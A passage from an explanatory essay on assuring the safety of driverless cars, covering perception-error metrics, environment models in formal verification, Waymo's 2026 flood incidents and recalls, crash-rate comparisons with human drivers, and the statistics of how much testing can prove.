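which settles at 0.4 m. If the steering errors are instead random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the car's position varies around the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.23 m.

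Feedback can correct bad steering because the controller can measure the result, but it doesn't correct an error in the measurement itself. If the perception network always places the car 0.3 m too far to the left, the controller steers until the reported distance from the centre is zero, and the car settles 0.3 m to the right of the centre. Averaging ten readings reduces independent random errors of about 1 m to about 0.3 m, but it leaves a constant 1 m error unchanged.

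The steering loop has a small u in Ross and colleagues' terms, because the effect of one wrong action soon fades. Engineers can sometimes prove this for a given machine, as in the crosswind proof, which covered a car whose position readings were never wrong by more than 0.25 units. If the errors exceed such a limit, or the road is too narrow for the remaining deviation, the same feedback may not keep the car on the road.

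### Which perception errors change the plan

Many perception errors have no effect on the driving. Standard accuracy scores may count missing a parked car in a distant side street, which is usually harmless, as equal to missing a car braking just ahead, which can be fatal. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan.

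They trained a network to predict where a car will be over about the next four seconds, as a probability for each small square of ground. It makes one set of predictions from the true objects and another from the detector's output. Write P for the probabilities based on the true objects and Q for those based on the detections. For each future moment, the score adds up

P × ln(P/Q)

over all the squares. The total is zero if the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged.

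Imagine a version with only two possible plans, in which the true objects lead to a 90% probability of stopping and a 10% probability of driving on. Missing the car in the side street leaves these figures alone, so the score is 0. If missing the braking car changes them to 20% and 80%, the score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Human judges sided with this score 79% of the time in scenes where it disagreed with standard ones. This comparison measured human judgement, not collision rates, and the method does not account for how other road users would react to the changed plan.

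In the closed-loop study of 16 detectors, two simpler planner-centred scores correlated less strongly with the number of collisions than ordinary average precision did. Both scores were based on the distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detections. The better one had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.90 for average precision and about 0.96 for average precision with more weight on nearby objects. The planner-centred scores may have done worse because a path can differ from the ideal one without being dangerous, for example when the car stops early. The study didn't test Philion and colleagues' own score.

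Kaul and colleagues instead calculated how hard the car would have to brake to make up for a miss. For a stationary object at distance d, a car at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

v²/(2(d − vt)).

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop for an object 50 m away, and at 4.2 m/s² for one 15 m away. The study counted a missed object as critical if stopping for it required braking at 4 m/s² or more. For falsely detected objects, it calculated how much speed the car would lose by braking for them. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds chosen for the study.

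The truly dangerous share is probably even smaller, because their calculation ignores lanes. In one of the two datasets, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, but say the scores can't replace closed-loop tests.

The direction of an error also matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World (2025)* counts a detection as unsafe if it overestimates the distance to an object's nearest surface by more than a set margin. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection (2026)* also proposes a safety-oriented score and checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation, which is stronger evidence than agreement with human judges.

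These scores can help an engineer replace a detector's overall error rate with the rate of errors that matter. But that rate also depends on the planner and the car's speed, so an engineer who changes the planner has to measure it again, as Bouzidi and colleagues' results with two planners suggest.

### When the rates can be combined

Engineers can add the components' error rates to get an upper limit on how often any component errs, whether or not the errors are independent. If five components each err in one case in 10,000, an error occurs in at most one case in 2,000. Likewise, two detectors both miss an object no more often than the better one does. These limits require rates measured in the situations the complete system encounters, and they are often too loose to be useful, as the limit based on the braking controller's contract was.

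Multiplying the components' error rates gives a much smaller number, but justifying it takes much more evidence. A robot arm that picks parts from a tray under constant factory lighting might satisfy the conditions. If the arm returns to the same position after every pick, and someone replaces the tray after a failed one, a mistake has little effect on the next image. Its developers can record thousands of picks and check whether failures occur in clusters.

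For a car, it makes more sense to count encounters with pedestrians than images. Developers can treat the camera, lidar and tracker as one unit and measure how often it loses a pedestrian for so long that the car cannot stop in time. This figure includes persistent misses and misses shared by both sensors. If the car returns to normal driving after each encounter, developers can reasonably combine the figures for separate encounters, as long as they keep day separate from night and wet roads separate from dry. They still have to test the planner and the brakes with the errors this unit makes, since a planner that works with perfect positions may fail when the unit loses a pedestrian for half a second.

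## Whether the model of the environment can be complete enough

Developers can measure a car's failures separately for day and night, or for wet and dry roads, only if they have thought of those conditions. Proofs, simulations and hazard analyses have the same limitation, because each depends on a description of the world the car will drive in. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a required property, Φ. The answer is "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E, but it may not apply to the real car if the real environment can do something that E leaves out.

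### Why "anything can happen" works for a device driver

In older applications of formal verification, engineers could avoid this problem by including more behavior in E than the real environment could produce. A device driver is the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware, such as a disk. The driver and the disk communicate through a small, well-defined set of signals. If the disk reports its status in one byte, there are only 256 possible reports, and engineers can let the model disk send any of them at any time, including in sequences that no real disk would produce. A driver that works with this model disk will also work with a real one. Allowing the unrealistic sequences adds little difficulty, because a well-written driver can respond to a nonsensical report by signalling an error.

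The same approach fails in traffic. Suppose two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, each at 20 m/s. If the model allows the other driver to do anything physically possible, she can swerve across the centre line when the cars are 20 m apart, half a second before they meet. No braking system can prevent that crash, so every design fails the analysis, good or bad. Seshia and colleagues expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

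Engineers therefore have to rule some behaviour out. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the follower's brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 8 m/s². If the car in front could stop dead, the follower would need a gap of 35 m, because it travels 10 m before its brakes act and 25 m while braking. If engineers assume that the car in front never slows at more than 8 m/s², a gap of 10 m is enough, because both cars need the same 25 m to stop once they are braking. The proof for 10 m is correct under that assumption, but if the car in front hits a stalled truck and stops almost instantly, the follower reaches it half a second later, still at 20 m/s.

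Engineers could instead weaken the requirement so that the car only has to avoid collisions it causes. They would then have to define what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do, which is much the same problem.

### What the model may leave out

Some of the gaps are variables that nobody has thought of. The braking proof specified a dry road because grip appears in the formula for stopping distance. Nothing in that formula would lead an engineer to ask whether a low sun behind a pedestrian hides her from the camera. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter. Each added variable also multiplies the amount of data needed. Ten variables with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, so collecting 100 images of each combination would require almost a billion images.

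Even with the right variables, engineers may not know how other people will behave. They can fit a model to recordings of human drivers and pedestrians, but its accuracy depends on the recordings and on the features its designers chose. A model that uses only a pedestrian's position and speed can't learn that people looking at their phones step out more often. People may also change their behaviour once driverless cars arrive, for instance by walking out in front of cars they expect to stop, and earlier recordings would not show this.

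Engineers may also know every relevant condition but misjudge how often each one occurs. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a million in ordinary weather and on one in 1,000 in heavy rain. If 1% of trips are in heavy rain, it fails about once in 91,000 trips. In a city where 5% of trips are in heavy rain, it fails about once in 20,000. The National Academies describe a similar problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital and another hospital then uses it on a very different mix of patients.

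A range can help when engineers are unsure of a probability. If they are sure that heavy rain affects at most 10% of trips, they can calculate that the car fails on no more than about one trip in 10,000. They can't calculate a limit like this for a condition that is missing from the model.

### Noticing that the car has left its domain

An operational design domain helps only if the car, or someone supervising it, notices when the car has left it. The National Academies give the example of a system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but detecting fog may require a learned vision component, which makes its own errors. This makes the safety argument circular, because the evidence for the perception network applies only in clear weather and the car relies on perception to determine whether the weather is clear.

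A more sensitive fog detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose it detects 99% of foggy minutes and wrongly reports fog in 1% of clear ones. If one minute in 1,000 is foggy, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. To train the detector, developers need examples of every way the car could leave its domain, so they have to think of those ways in advance.

New things also appear inside the domain. A car approved for city streets in good weather will eventually encounter a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. A novelty detector is supposed to catch this by comparing the network's internal representation of an object with those of familiar objects. However, the National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires.

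A network trained to distinguish pedestrians from cars may need to represent little more than an object's outline. A person on an electric scooter has roughly the outline of a pedestrian. If the network doesn't represent the wheels, a novelty detector that relies on its representation won't flag the rider as unfamiliar. The planner may then predict that she will move 3 m in the next two seconds, but at 7 m/s she will cover 14 m.

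It is hard to measure how often a novelty detector fails like this. Once developers have pictures of a new object, they usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can hold some pictures back for a test, but the result is a fair estimate only if the new objects the system meets later resemble the ones in those pictures. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

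They recommend that a system act cautiously when it is uncertain, for example by slowing down as it approaches an unidentified object to give its cameras a better view. They also recommend that developers continually collect examples of each new thing, retrain the perception networks and adjust the planner. This is sensible, but the car still has to handle its first encounters with the new thing safely, and each retraining can disturb other components through entanglement.

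### Waymo and the flooded roads

WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car in San Antonio had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April. On 20 April, floodwater from Salado Creek swept away another empty car, which crews recovered four days later.

Waymo described the second incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May. The car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water without stopping.

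Waymo's model of the world therefore included floodwater, and the car detected it but responded wrongly. Slowing down for a better view makes sense for an unidentified object, but a closer view of muddy water doesn't show how deep it is.

Later on 20 April, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain so that they would be less likely to encounter a flooded road. The remedy was interim, and NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final one was still under development.

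Nine days after that letter, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the alerts were only one of its sources of weather information (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

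The restrictions could work only if Waymo knew in time that a street was likely to flood. The National Academies' circularity argument is about learned detectors, but the Atlanta incident shows that a late weather signal can cause the same problem, even if no neural network makes a mistake.

Waymo then stopped service in whole cities. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston by 21 May, and that San Antonio had been on pause since late April. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Keeping the cars off the road before a storm is a crude restriction that leaves the city without the service, but it doesn't depend on a car judging the water correctly or on an alert arriving within minutes.

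Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes alerts that react quickly to heavy rain, and software that is better at detecting floodwater and changing course. The service opened to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Improving both the alerts and the car's response is reasonable, since either can fail. We will know whether the changes are enough only after more storms.

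### When someone chooses the worst case

Error rates from ordinary driving measure how often harmful conditions arise by chance, but an attacker can create those conditions deliberately. Suppose one ordinary road scene in a billion contains a pattern that makes a network overlook a stop sign. If someone finds such a pattern and puts it on a sign, every car that uses the network may miss that sign every time it passes, so the one-in-a-billion rate no longer applies there.

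The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. They add that the best networks' accuracy under such attacks had not risen much above 70% on an established robustness benchmark.

If engineers drop the probabilities and let the attacker do anything, every design is unsafe, as with the swerving driver. They therefore need to assume some limit on the attacker, such as how much of an image the attacker can change. Verification tools can prove some results under such a limit, as in the competition's image problems, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

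### Assumptions that the car can check

Seshia and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete model of traffic, so they propose working out which assumptions about the environment the proof needs and choosing ones that the system can check as it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, these might concern the speeds of nearby vehicles, whether humans are driving them, and what those drivers seem to intend. Ideally the assumptions would be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee covers more situations, but engineers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor. When Seshia and colleagues wrote, researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

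As with any runtime monitor, the warning has to come while the car can still act. The following car in the earlier example can't usefully monitor the assumption that the car in front won't stop dead, because the crash would come half a second after the assumption failed. Engineers could remove the assumption by requiring a 35 m gap, but on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Waymo's flood restrictions in Atlanta also relied on a warning that came too late, after the flooding had begun.

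Seshia and colleagues also recommend learning the environment model from data, updating it, and carrying the uncertainty in its parameters through the analysis. They had used driving simulators with human subjects to model how people drive. Learning from data helps with unknown behaviour and unknown probabilities, but less with missing variables, because a model can't learn about something the data don't record.

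### Testing whether a new place fits the model

Developers who have verified a car for one city may want to know whether the result holds in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step way to calculate this.

1. **Abstraction.** They divide the possible states of the system into small tiles and, like Cleaveland and colleagues, estimate a range for each of perception's error rates in each tile.
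2. **Verification.** A standard tool looks for the worst case within those ranges and calculates a minimum probability that the system is safe.
3. **Validation.** They collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the error rates there fall within the ranges from the first step.

As a simple example of the validation step, suppose the verified model allows a detector to miss up to 10% of obstacles. Before testing in the new city, the engineers treat every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the detector then misses 5 obstacles out of 100, the probability that its true miss rate is within the limit is about 95%. If it misses 15, the probability is about 4%. In the second case the safety proof is still mathematically valid, but the model it relies on almost certainly doesn't match the car's environment.

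The result is a guarantee with two probabilities, such as "we are 95% confident that the system is safe in at least 99% of runs in this environment". An engineer can report lower confidence as the new environment differs more from the old one, without having to declare the whole proof valid or invalid.

Peper and colleagues tested this first on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting either of two barriers. The agent used no camera, and artificial noise replaced perception errors. They divided its area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. Across the ten starting points they checked, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% for the farthest to 84% for the nearest.

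They then ran the agent 1,000 times in each of several environments. In some of these they shifted its estimates of the target's position by a constant amount.

| Environment | Number tested | Runs that succeeded | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units | 10 | 2.5%–50.5% | 0.00 |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test. Even in the mildest shifted environment, the agent failed about half the time, which an engineer would notice by watching it. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether the verified model covered those environments. Developers most need help with these smaller shifts, where a car still seems to drive normally.

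The fit was also only 0.65 to 0.78 when nothing had changed. These figures are medians over all the tiles, so up to half the tiles may fit worse. A model of a car's environment could have a good median fit and still fit badly in every tunnel. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few data points made the worst-case figure too low to be informative, but their formal guarantee is for the more conservative worst-case method.

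The choice of tiles also had a large effect. In a small comparison with the same agent, reducing tile width from 1.0 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed safety from 3.6% to 69.5% but lowered the fit from 0.46 to 0.31. Wider probability ranges had the opposite effect. They were more likely to include the new environment, but they lowered the guaranteed safety because the verification tool had to consider worse cases.

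A second test did use images. A simulated car had to build up speed to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from noisy pictures. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 99.9% from two of the starting states, but in both the car was already close to the top and moving fast. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their models become large and slow to check, and that estimating the fit tile by tile takes a lot of data. A real car has far more than the two state variables in these examples.

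The validation data also have to include the conditions that matter. If a company tested its cars in a new city during a dry month, its model of the environment could fit the data very well, but the company wouldn't learn whether the model was accurate during floods.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

An engineer can combine a proof with an estimate of how often its assumptions fail:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the model holds) + P(the model does not hold).

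Suppose a proof limits failures to one trip in a million when its assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail on one trip in 10,000. The limit for all trips is then about one in 9,900. Making the proven limit ten times stricter barely changes this figure, while halving how often the assumptions fail nearly halves it. A fallback that gets the car safely through 99% of the trips on which an assumption fails would lower the overall limit to about one in 500,000.

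Such a guarantee is most useful where someone can enforce the assumptions. The owner of a warehouse can fence off its robots, fix the lighting and keep visitors out, so the second term in the formula can be very small. Nobody can control a city street that way. The proof is still useful there because it identifies the conditions engineers need to monitor and the margins they must keep. But it doesn't show how often those conditions fail, so for a car on public roads the second term has to be measured by driving.

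## How much testing and operating experience can show

Measuring failures by driving has an advantage over analysing the parts because it counts the effects of every interaction, including those nobody thought of. If a tracker loses a pedestrian when a label flickers, or a remote agent gives a wrong answer, any crash that follows enters the record. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or work out how often the camera and the lidar miss the same object. Supporters of this approach argue that a long enough record can support a safety case even if engineers cannot derive the system's safety from its components. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to test this argument.

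### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which it estimates from police records and official traffic figures. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

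| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the reductions, and the approximate counts are calculated from them. The intervals in the table account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark.

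The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, and Waymo had 15. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected and 88 recorded. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some categories still have too few crashes to draw a conclusion. For example, airbags opened in 9 head-on crashes where Waymo expected 13 from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant.

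Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A company counts crashes involving its own vehicles, so its record should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

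Many crashes also go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. In its September announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the 1,024 expected crashes minus the 183 recorded ones, so it depends on this correction. Without any correction, the benchmark would fall by about a third and the reduction would still be roughly 74%, so it is more certain that there is a benefit than how large it is.

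Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate count of crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases from 1,692 records, which left 736 crashes. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

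Only 22% of the crashes passed this test, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes, the estimated reduction is between 60% and 76%.

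The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. Even if they had wrongly excluded 32 Waymo crashes, which would raise their count by half, the reduction would still be about 53%. Their study is a preprint and covers less driving than Waymo's latest figures, but it found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%.

The results by city vary more. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on little driving. The San Francisco reduction may be low partly because the researchers compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts its own benchmark towards the busier districts where its cars drive most.

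IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish enough about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes make up 40% of human crashes but only 10% of a company's, the company probably handles intersections relatively well. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every category would have the same mix as they do, so this method can't establish whether a company's cars are safe.

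### What the crash figures leave out

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' argument that the comparison mainly shows the benefit of modern automatic braking, because the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study's second benchmark was recent human-driven vehicles with driver-assistance systems, and Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these vehicles. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

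The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of Waymo crashes, so adding more human driving to the benchmark would hardly change the intervals. Infobae also notes that Waymo's total is tiny compared with the about three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but that gap matters less than it seems.

The record covers only some kinds of driving. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo does drive on freeways, but it paused that service in Phoenix and elsewhere in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

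The crash figures also miss some dangerous behaviour. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, because police data work that way. If a Waymo car causes two others to collide but isn't hit itself, the crash doesn't count. Illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody don't count either. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its school-bus recall, so the fault didn't affect the statistics. Koopman similarly complains that overall safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures.

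These objections limit what one can infer from the record, but they don't account for a reduction this large in ordinary injury crashes, which two groups found using different methods.

### How much does a clean record prove?

A system that has never failed may still have a substantial failure rate. Suppose it fails with probability p on each mile, independently of other miles. The probability of n miles without a failure is

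(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To find the 95% upper limit on p, set this probability to 5%. Then pn = ln 20, which is about 3, so

p ≤ 3/n.

A million miles without a failure rules out failure rates above about three per million miles, but not a rate of two per million. If the true rate were above three per million, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures over that distance.

Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because its cars had none in either city. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the cars drove in each city.

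| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, even the upper limit is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a clean record about 15% of the time, so the result there proves very little. An earlier Waymo announcement (2026), covering driving up to the end of March, was the first to include Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes there and Waymo had none. A fleet of average human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

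Kalra and Paddock (2016), two RAND researchers, applied this calculation to deaths in *Driving to Safety*. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, their developers would need

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. If the developers wanted to know the fatality rate to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks with its square root and (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't collect this evidence by test driving before they put the cars on sale.

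Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal the first of these distances, but the record includes a death. In September 2025, according to the Tucson news article *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. A comparison that ignores fault has to include this death, though few people would blame the Waymo for it. With one death in the record, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths, and it counts them with serious injuries.

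Aviation has a stricter target: catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system are commonly required to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA explained why testing couldn't demonstrate this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the same rule, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on 1,000 computers running in parallel. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody could justify assuming that the programs failed independently. Gottschalk and colleagues later ran into the same difficulty with neural networks.

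### Using minor crashes to predict serious ones

Developers can get results sooner by counting more frequent events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) considered 6.1 million miles with trained operators enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates after only about one million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco. At Waymo's current benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had about 0.4 serious-injury crashes in that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

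Minor crashes can predict serious ones only if the ratio between them is known, and that ratio can differ from one driver to another. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. If Waymo's cars had the same ratio, their 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but there were only 3. For another system, the human ratio could predict too few serious crashes. A car that brakes very well but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian might have few minor crashes and still be more likely to kill someone.

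### Why interactions make rare failures harder to find

Suppose 20 unusual conditions, such as low sun, a dirty lens or a delayed message, each occur on 1% of trips, independently of one another. A test team can easily find enough trips with any one of them. But a particular group of three that makes the car fail would occur on only one trip in a million, and there are 1,140 possible groups of three. Component tests usually create only the conditions that affect the component being tested. For example, the camera team may test low sun and the network team delayed messages, and both tests will pass without either team combining the two conditions.

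A large fleet can find some of these failures. Infobae reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. At that rate, a combination of three conditions that occurs once in a million trips would come up about every two weeks. If the failure also required a fourth, independent condition that occurs in one trip in 100, it would come up about once in four years. Each further condition of that kind would multiply the wait by 100.

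If a system completes 100 million trips without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three in 100 million trips, whatever might cause the failures. Interactions between learned components don't change that calculation, but they make it harder to lower that limit by testing the components separately. They also make it harder to assume that the next 100 million trips will resemble those already completed.

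The simple formula also assumes that failures are independent. But a company's cars may all run the same software, so one mistake can cause trouble throughout the fleet on the same day. A sudden flood might do the same. A thousand cars in one storm therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

### What a new version can inherit

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting the record by version would leave fewer crashes in each group, and it points out that studies of automatic braking often pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to estimate how much harm the service has caused or prevented so far, but a passenger needs to know about the safety of the version installed in the car.

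Engineers don't have to restart the count after each update if they use what they know from earlier versions. Most of the software may be unchanged, and developers will have rerun thousands of old tests. With Bayesian statistics, engineers can use this knowledge to assign initial probabilities to different failure rates, then revise those probabilities as the car drives.

The answer depends heavily on what they assume at the start. Suppose they treat every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability of driving m more miles without one is

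n/(n + m).

Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that when a system has run for a long time without failure, that record alone gives only an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failure. A better prediction requires knowledge beyond the operating record.

For example, suppose a company is sure that its old version had one serious failure per 100 million miles. It thinks there's a 90% chance that an update leaves this rate alone, and a 10% chance that it introduces a fault that causes one failure per million miles. The expected rate for the new version is

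0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 failures per million miles,

or about one in 9 million miles. This is 11 times worse than the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt about the update. Driving the old version for another billion miles would hardly help.

Driving the new version 3 million miles without a failure would lower the probability of the fault from 10% to about 0.6%, because the chance of such a record is about 5% if the fault is present and about 97% if it is not. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo's claim that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the whole fleet would cover that distance in less than a week.

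A smaller fault takes much longer to rule out. If the bad update caused one failure per 10 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a failure to get a similar result. That would take more than seven weeks, and by then the company may have replaced the version it was testing.

For the old record to count in this way, three things have to be true:

- The company has evidence for the 90%. If its last 50 updates made nothing worse, the 3/n rule still allows up to 6% of updates to be harmful, provided the next update is the same kind of change.
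- It chose the starting probabilities before seeing how the new version drove, and included faults small enough to escape notice for months.
- The new version faces the same mix of conditions, or the company can correct for the difference.

If a company knows its failure rate at each kind of junction, in rain and in the dark, it can reweight those rates for a new city's streets and weather. Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance carries over between cities. The human benchmark rises from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, where driving is more difficult, while Waymo's rate rises far less, from 0.56 to 0.67.

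Reweighting works only for conditions already in the record. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, and the company is preparing to start driverless service in Denver, which does. It is also testing its system in a different vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The earlier miles still help predict how the software will respond to a cyclist on a dry road, but the record has no snowy miles to reweight.

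Waymo decides whether to release a version using a safety case it prepares beforehand, not these crash figures. It uses the operating record to check whether the process behind that safety case works. This is sensible, but it means that even the company with the longest record needs other evidence for each new release.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also search for situations in which the car will fail. Engineers call this falsification because they are trying to disprove the claim that the system is safe. They state a requirement, such as staying at least 2 m from every obstacle, and use a program to choose the conditions for a simulated drive. If the car's closest distance to an obstacle is 5 m, it meets the requirement by a margin of 3 m. The program then changes the conditions to try to reduce this margin. A negative margin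 means the car has violated the requirement.

Cameras make the search for crashes very large, because every pixel can vary. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposes a way to reduce it. The method first runs the system with two substitutes for the perception network, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the car is safe with both or crashes with both, the network's answer doesn't affect the outcome. The search can then concentrate on situations where the car crashes only with the substitute that is always wrong.

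For example, the car from the braking proof needs 29 m to stop from 20 m/s, including the distance it travels in the 0.2 seconds before full braking. It will hit an obstacle less than 29 m away even with perfect perception. In a 5-second simulation, the car travels 100 m if it never brakes, so it can't reach an obstacle farther away than that. At this speed, the analyst therefore needs to look for perception errors only when the obstacle is between 29 m and 100 m away. At 10 m/s, the range is about 8 m to 50 m.

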